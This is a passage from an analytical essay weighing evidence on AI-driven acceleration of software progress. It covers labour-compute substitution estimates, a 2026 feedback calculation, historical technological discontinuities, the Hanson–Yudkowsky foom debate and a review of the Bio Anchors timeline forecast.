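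For their other software fields, they counted research paper authors and could compare that count only with an average rate of progress. The resulting ranges are wide: 0.2 to 3.1 for linear programming, 0.5 to 3.7 for the data needs of game-playing systems, and 1.3 to 6.9 for Boolean satisfiability. Counting only authors also credits them with any progress that came from their faster computers. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* concludes that the data are not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

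The size of this error could decide the question. A forum summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives growth rates for a leading laboratory that correspond to about 2.3-fold a year for staff, 3.7-fold for research compute and 3-fold for algorithmic efficiency. It gives compute a weight of two-thirds. From these figures we can calculate *r* in three ways:

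| Method | *r* |
|---|---|
| Count only staff as an input | 1.3 |
| Count staff and compute | 0.96 |
| Count both, then hold compute fixed | 0.32 |

An estimate that counts only staff implies that progress would accelerate, but one that also counts compute implies that it would fade quickly once the supply of chips stopped growing. The last figure assumes that *σ* is exactly 1. If labour can replace compute more easily than this implies, the loss would be smaller.

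### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. If labour and compute are good substitutes, a company should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. So they estimated *σ* from how strongly compute per employee responded to that relative price.

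Their main estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. But research might depend on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, rather than on the amount of compute. Allowing for this lowered the estimate to −0.10. The economic model doesn't permit a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour is worthless without extra experiments.

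The same spending data can support opposite conclusions about whether compute can substitute for labour. Suppose wages double, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and the largest training run becomes 100 times as big. Relative to labour, an operation is now 20 times cheaper, but an experiment the size of the largest run is five times more expensive, because its cost has risen tenfold while wages have only doubled. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. If we count compute in operations, they have shifted their spending towards something that became cheaper, as people do with substitutes. If we count it in large experiments, they have spent more on something that became more expensive, which suggests they couldn't easily replace it with labour.

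Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with several changes.

| Version | *σ* for raw compute | *σ* for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the elasticity of 0.89 in the last row is below 1, which makes labour and compute weak complements. This matters less in practice than in the formal conditions, because with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would still let research effort grow more than 300-fold before it reached the ceiling.

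The weakest part of the data is research compute, which companies seldom disclose. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other R&D work that year for every dollar it spent on final training runs. The figures may differ partly because the sources define training differently, but a constant ratio is a strong assumption in any case. It implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. In effect, that estimate only tests whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when labour was relatively expensive.

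Compute at the leading companies has grown faster than staff for years, which gives some reason to doubt that labour and *raw* compute are strong complements. If *σ* were around 0.5, staff would by now be the bottleneck and more compute would be nearly useless, yet companies keep paying for it. This argument doesn't apply to near-frontier experiments, because the largest training runs have grown too, and a company with 100 times as much compute may be able to run no more of these experiments than before.

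### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

People who expect a software explosion argue that software progress would ease the shortage of experiment compute as well as supply labour. If new methods triple efficiency, researchers can train a model of a given capability with a third of the compute, so the same chips should support three times as many experiments.

Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't let a company run more experiments if those experiments have to keep up with the best models, since the algorithms raise the effective compute of the largest training run and the experiments equally. Suppose a company has enough research compute for 900 experiments, each a hundredth the size of its largest run, and its methods become three times as efficient. If models as capable as last year's test models can still teach it what it needs, it can now run 2,700 experiments.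 If each experiment must remain a hundredth the size of the largest run, it can still run only 900, though each now produces a more capable model.

So the reply depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small models, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the nanochat speed records, changes that an AI system found on a 12-layer model also worked on a 24-layer one. But Kaplan's rule for dividing a training budget was wrong because it came from models that were too small. Whitfill and Wu treat skill at extrapolation as fixed. If AIs doing research were much better at it than people, they could replace large experiments with small ones, and the compute shortage would ease just as the workforce grew.

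### A calculation for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating *σ*. They ask instead how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly more capable, however labour and compute combine to produce it. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

return to research × effect of efficiency on capability × productivity gain per unit of capability > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built on the method of the Rosetta Stone paper, and fill in the factors as follows:

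- **Return to research: 1.** Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and they assume that research inputs triple as well.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability: 6.5.** Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with about 4.5 more points on the index. They assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.
- **Productivity gain per point: about 9%.** Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, the company's AI model. The models released since early 2025, when such gains were close to zero, had improved by 16 points, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply to about four.

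1 × 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.59

The product would reach 1 if each point raised research productivity by about 15% (1 / 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

With a product of 0.59, the feedback helps but progress still slows down. If the return to research is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. The better AI raises research effort only about 1.5-fold (2^0.59), so each doubling takes about a third longer than the last if we ignore duplicated work.

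Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calibration and say there is almost no evidence on the productivity gain. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. The figure also applies to tasks that people do, and labour is only one input to research. If labour accounted for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour would raise total research effort only 1.6-fold, and the product would fall to about 0.19.

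The return to research is no more certain, because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the product recalculated for three rates of algorithmic progress and two levels of reported productivity, keeping the original assumption that research inputs triple each year.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Productivity up 2× | Productivity up 4× |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.10 | 0.21 |
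| 3× | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10× | 0.59 | 1.18 |

(The middle entry on the right is 0.56 instead of 0.59 because the 9% is rounded.) At Anson Ho's guess of 10-fold a year, a true fourfold gain would already put AI past the threshold.

A second method makes the threshold look more distant. The productivity gain per point should roughly equal the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 that reflects the value of better AI relative to more AI. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend more than half of their R&D budgets on running AI for the gain to exceed 15%. Companies don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. They warn that the range from 0.15 to 0.3 comes from older models.

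However, the 9% is an average over a period in which the gains were probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If three-quarters of the fourfold gain, in log terms, came with the most recent eight points, the gain per point would be 13% and the product about 0.85.

### What the laboratories report

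The evidence that the gains are growing comes mostly from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect several self-reported figures from 2026:

- Anthropic stated that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025.
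- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures how fast AI is improving. More code doesn't mean proportionally more research, particularly if AI writes longer programs than people would. The share that rose 100-fold is an input, and it must have started at 1% or less. If a company uses far more AI but its progress doesn't speed up to match, it is getting a lower return on its inputs.

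Outside evidence suggests smaller gains. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though this is also self-reported. The system cards that companies publish with their models show mixed results. On optimisation problems, the models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

METR also tested how far AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the results. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' costs included their experiments, so more money would have bought more compute, but in this test they seem to have lacked good ideas. However, the result comes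 from a single run, and better models may keep finding improvements for longer.

Progress could also come in spurts, because AI is better at improving some parts of training than others. Even a 100-fold gain on a step that uses half of the compute would not quite double overall efficiency, by the same arithmetic that Brooks applied to programmers. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the rest.

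### Measurements that would decide the question

A company could test whether labour can replace experiment compute by giving its research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomising compute budgets in this way. Cunningham and colleagues suggest saving money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. They also suggest an even cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

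Doubling labour would tell us little about *σ*, though. In the earlier table, it raises research effort 1.33-fold if *σ* is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if it is 2, a difference smaller than the error in any manager's guess. With 100 times the labour, research effort rises 2-fold in the first case and 30-fold in the second. A useful experiment would therefore have to increase labour enormously while holding compute fixed, and only AI labour is cheap enough for that.

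Studying the effect of the limit on training requires different data. Companies could publish how much compute each new method saves at several model sizes, including methods they dropped. This would show how much of recent progress would continue if training runs stopped growing, and how often small experiments correctly predict the results of large ones. Figures for annual spending on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research would improve estimates of the return to research.

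The productivity gain per point is the least certain factor in the 2026 calculation and probably the easiest to test. A company could randomly assign some of its researchers an AI model four points less capable than the one their colleagues use, give everyone the same compute budget, and count completed research instead of lines of code. The group with the better model would get about 40% more done if the gain is 9% per point, and about 75% more if it is at the 15% threshold.

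## What historical cases can establish about the pace of progress

Until companies run experiments like these, forecasters have to infer what AI researchers would achieve from what human researchers have achieved. This inference depends on four conditions:

1. The cases are representative. Fields that people remember for rapid progress will overstate the usual rate.
2. The measure tracks something that matters, not just something that is easy to record.
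3. We know the research inputs. A burst of progress can come from a good idea or from a burst of spending.
4. The inputs stay comparable when the researcher is a machine.

We also need to distinguish how fast a technology improves from how smoothly. If we knew only that chess programs improved smoothly, we couldn't tell whether they took ten years or a thousand to overtake people.

### Jumps in older technologies

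Much of the evidence on smoothness comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. It defines a *discontinuity* as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict, and measures its size in years. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800 units, it delivers 100 years' worth of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigators recorded discontinuities of more than 10 years and called those of at least 100 years *large*. They called a discontinuity *robust* if they judged that it clearly departed from the past trend.

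AI Impacts' investigation of discontinuous progress examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 came from ten events.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
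| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
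| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that some of these jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. Planes got faster after 1903, but none could take the Atlantic speed record from ships until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. A single flight then raised the record speed about fourfold. Steady gains in AI might likewise do little for research until a system can finish a whole project without help.

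In AI, the investigators found no discontinuity that put progress more than ten years ahead of the previous trend. Chess ratings rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a 2008 rating four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet was also less than ten years ahead, although only two years of contest results preceded it.

These findings do not rule out an alarming leap, because the study measures each jump in years of progress at the technology's own past rate. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a sudden gain of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000-fold. A method that improved efficiency tenfold overnight would put the field only about two years ahead of its trend.

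Whether progress counts as smooth also depends on the curve we expect. For the Royal Navy's largest warships, AI Impacts counted eleven discontinuities in tonnage and six in displacement when it expected linear or exponential growth. It counted none when it expected a hyperbola, which rises ever faster towards infinity at a fixed date. Ship size appeared to be heading for such a date in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years. A software explosion with returns to research that stayed above 1 would follow a curve similar to a hyperbola, so it could be extremely fast without any discontinuity.

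Discontinuities often accompany changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace warns that the count was quick and needs checking.

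### Selection, measures and inputs

AI Impacts (2019) searched specifically for discontinuous progress, so its cases are not representative. It collected about ninety suggestions of possible discontinuities, many from replies to questions on Facebook and Quora. Of the 38 trends it examined, 12 (32%) had a large, robust discontinuity, a rate AI Impacts treats as roughly an upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts 12 big discontinuities in 50 technologies and assumes that a third of them would prove large and robust. This gives 4 in 50, or 8%, which it says might still be too high.

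A random sample would not end the argument, because people also disagree about which technologies resemble AI. Yudkowsky, quoted in Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again*, complains of "reference class tennis", in which everyone has a different analogy and there is no limit to how many analogies people can find.

Whether progress counts as a jump can depend on the measure. The ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time in size, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss until they sold it. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. Such mismatches may be common. Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. An AI benchmark may be closer to a ship's tonnage than to its profits, so a jump in scores need not bring an equal jump in useful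 research.

The research inputs are also unknown for nuclear weapons. The energy per weight of explosives had risen about fourfold in a thousand years, to about twice that of TNT. It then rose to about 4,500 times that of TNT, an increase of 11 doublings. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. Each doubling of research effort yielded about 11 doublings of energy per weight if the project doubled all the effort ever spent on explosives, but only about 1.1 if it multiplied that effort a thousandfold. We also don't know how much of the earlier work in nuclear physics to count as research on explosives.

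### A few deep ideas or many small gains

Starting in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether AI would make such a jump. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges. Yudkowsky expected AI to "go foom", meaning that within weeks or hours a single system would improve itself until it was far ahead of everything else.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, traces this to a disagreement about insights. Yudkowsky thought that about ten deep insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from superhuman AI. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind as capable as a person's. On this view, a small group that found the missing ideas could leap ahead without buying more chips.

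Hanson thought most useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. He credited recent successes in AI mainly to cheaper hardware, which let people apply old methods more vigorously. He expected improvements to spread between projects and the whole economy to speed up together.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat one of the world's best Go players, and Yudkowsky said the progress confirmed his predictions. Hanson replied in *How Different AGI Software* that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance in one product, but that such advances are rare and average out over a nation. A system competent at nearly every mental task would have the scope of a nation's economy rather than that of a single product like a Go program. Hanson wanted to see a formal dataset of software innovations in which some kind of AI showed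 unusually large and general leaps before he would change his mind.

One reader gave an example from Arimaa, another board game. The winning program had gained about 400 rating points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. If "a couple" means two, the two largest changes supplied about 40% of the gain, which gives some support to both sides.

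AlphaGo Zero followed AlphaGo in 2017, using one neural network instead of two and training on no human games. It reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that Hanson had expected accumulated human knowledge to prevent rapid gains, yet the program played better without centuries of Go theory. He added that DeepMind had pulled ahead without buying components from many specialised firms. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than professionals, without any self-improvement. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted this speed and had lost money betting against it.

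Hanson considered it very weak evidence because his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly. Computers had long been better than people at sorting lists, for example. Finding another simple, powerful tool did not show that only a few remained.

AlphaGo Zero also shows that years of human effort can be a poor guide to how long a machine will need. People took centuries to develop the theory of Go, and the program surpassed it in three days. But each practice game took little time and compute and ended in a clear win or loss. An AI system that invents a training method must wait for a training run to find out whether it works, so we can't infer from the speed-up in Go how much faster AI research would go.

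### Language models and the score so far

Both sides also claim support from language models. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler design and more general abilities than even he had argued for, and that Hanson would have expected developers to train a separate system for each domain. The reviewer searched the debate for a clear statement of this prediction by Yudkowsky and found none. One point in Hanson's favor is that developers train language models on a large fraction of all human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge he thought essential. Another is that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 to a hundred or so small improvements rather than a few big ones.

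The table summarises the review. Cyc is a database of facts that people entered by hand, and a brain emulation is a detailed computer copy of a person's brain.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better prediction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
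| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| What matters most? | Algorithms | Computing power and knowledge | Hanson |
| Can a good design replace human knowledge? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| How many insights does AI need? | Few | Many | Leans towards Hanson |

For each question, the reviewer asked whose followers would have been more surprised by later events, and put Hanson slightly ahead overall. One commenter objected that predictions people still disagree about after the event may have been too vague to count as forecasts.

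The conclusion about computing power describes how AI actually progressed, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about old desktops, because nobody knows what the best possible program could do on one. The idea is true of chess, at least, since Hippke found that modern software could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 processor. The number of insights is also less certain than the table implies. Most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues studied came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla balance. These look like a few deep ideas, but their value depended on growing computing power.

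Hanson did worse on timing. In 2017 he said that at past rates of progress, human-level AI might take centuries. By 2026, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### A forecast that depended on algorithmic progress

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews the best-known forecast of the early 2020s, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra was forecasting "transformative" AI, which she defined in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25.

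Her method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology, such as the computation in a human brain or in the whole of evolution.
2. Estimate how fast spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would increase effective compute.
3. Find the year in which effective compute would reach the requirement.

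Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She started from Hernandez and Brown's estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months, and from a colleague's reading of Grace's six domains, which gave 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers could not yet work on it directly, as they could on those narrow tasks, and because training it might require progress on several separate problems, such as vision and language.

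The resulting estimate of algorithmic progress was about 30% a year. In 2025 John Crox compared the forecast with Epoch AI's newer figures, which put algorithmic progress at about 200% a year, or 3-fold. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. In log terms, the low estimate of algorithmic progress explains about three-quarters of that gap.

Suppose effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the increase the review describes. The table shows how many years this would take at constant growth rates. Cotra's figures imply that physical compute grows 2.8-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates 3.6-fold.

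| Algorithmic progress per year | Compute grows 2.8× a year | Compute grows 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 21 years | 18 years |
| 3× | 13 years | 12 years |
| 10× | 8 years | 8 years |

Changing only the algorithmic rate from 1.3 to 3 removes eight years. Correcting only the growth of compute removes about three.

The review attributes the error to measuring progress at AlexNet's accuracy, an easy target, when progress at the frontier was faster. If so, the estimate failed the second condition, that the measure be tied to what matters. However, Erdil and Besiroglu found a faster rate near the same accuracy, which suggests that the easy target may not be the main reason. Cotra also contributed to the error by lengthening the 16-month halving time to about 30 months, which accounts for roughly 30% of the gap, in log terms, between her rate and the later estimate.

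Cotra's original median forecast for transformative AI was around 2050. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the first revision in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons for the shorter timeline were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training AI on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress. A reader of the update asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every two and a half years, since newer data suggested about one year.

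Davidson's 2023 model, which built on Cotra's and added AI's contribution to its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Crox reran it with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030. The review notes that this date matches current opinion, but the match isn't independent confirmation, since the people who hold that opinion have seen the same trends. The corrected rate is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues estimate small-scale algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year, which is closer to Cotra's assumption than to Epoch AI's figure.

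Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the original forecast for using single values for such rates instead of ranges. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as the current median. A range that included 3-fold progress would have made an early date much less surprising.

### What history can refute

A single historical counterexample can refute a universal claim. Software has improved, and at least one technology has jumped a century ahead of its trend. Speech recognition results plateaued and then improved again, so a plateau need not be permanent. AlphaGo Zero showed that a machine can surpass human experts without learning from them, at least in a game with fixed rules.

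Historical frequencies can only change the odds we give to a sudden jump in AI progress. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year, or about a 1% chance per decade, and even that is probably too high because of how it chose its cases. This suggests that AI is unlikely to make a century's worth of progress in one jump, but the evidence is weak if AI research is automated in the next decade, since that happened in no past decade. Similarly, most software improves through many small gains, which makes it less likely that one laboratory will get far ahead with a single idea. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports that examples of big innovations that greatly improved a system could change his view, so even he treats this pattern as evidence rather than a law.

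No historical case involves a research workforce that grew hundreds of times larger while its stock of chips stayed fixed. Past growth also cannot show how much efficiency remains to be found, because a trend can look much the same whether its limit is near or far. The size of the Royal Navy's ships, for example, was still rising steeply just before it stalled.
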